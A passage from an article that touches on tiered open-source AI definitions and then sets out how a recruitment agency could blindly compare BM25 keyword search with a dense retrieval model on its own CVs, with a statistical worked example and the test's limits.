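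The Open Source Initiative, which helped draft the document, notes that the document's second tier is stricter than the 2024 definition because it lets developers withhold data only when sharing it is impossible. The tiers would help a buyer who sees a model advertised as "open", but even a model in the top tier could be impossible to interpret.

### A test on one's own data

A small organisation can't settle this dispute, but it can find out what it would gain from software it can't read. Take a recruitment agency with 2,000 CVs on file and records of 100 past vacancies. It could compare BM25 with a dense model as follows:

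1. Decide how large an improvement would justify using the dense model.
2. Set aside 50 vacancies. Use the other 50 to find missing synonyms and add them to the keyword search.
3. Run the 50 reserved vacancies through both systems and keep the top ten CVs from each.
4. Remove the names, mix the CVs together, and have two recruiters mark the suitable ones without knowing which system found them.
5. Count the vacancies for which each system found at least three suitable people.
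6. For CVs near tenth place in the dense ranking, swap names between groups and within groups, and count who enters or leaves the top ten.
7. Read the keyword search's remaining failures and note whose CVs it missed.

Fifty vacancies may be too few to show which system is better, and even 100 may not be enough. Suppose that, out of 100 vacancies, both systems succeed on 72, only the dense model on 14, only the keyword search on 6, and neither on 8. The dense model leads by 86 to 78, but if the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would still occur about 12% of the time. With 400 vacancies and the same proportions, the split would be 56 to 24, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

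If the dense model performs clearly better, the agency could still use BM25 to produce the shortlist and use the dense model only to suggest synonyms, with a recruiter approving each one. The agency would lose some accuracy but could explain every score.

The test has several limits. The recruiters see only CVs that at least one system found, so a suitable person whom both missed never appears in the count. Vacancies written for an old keyword search may be full of keywords, which favours BM25. If only 15 of the 2,000 CVs come from people who trained abroad, the agency can learn almost nothing about how either system treats them as a group. The test also doesn't check the recruiters' own judgement of who is suitable, so a system that reproduces their prejudices will score well.
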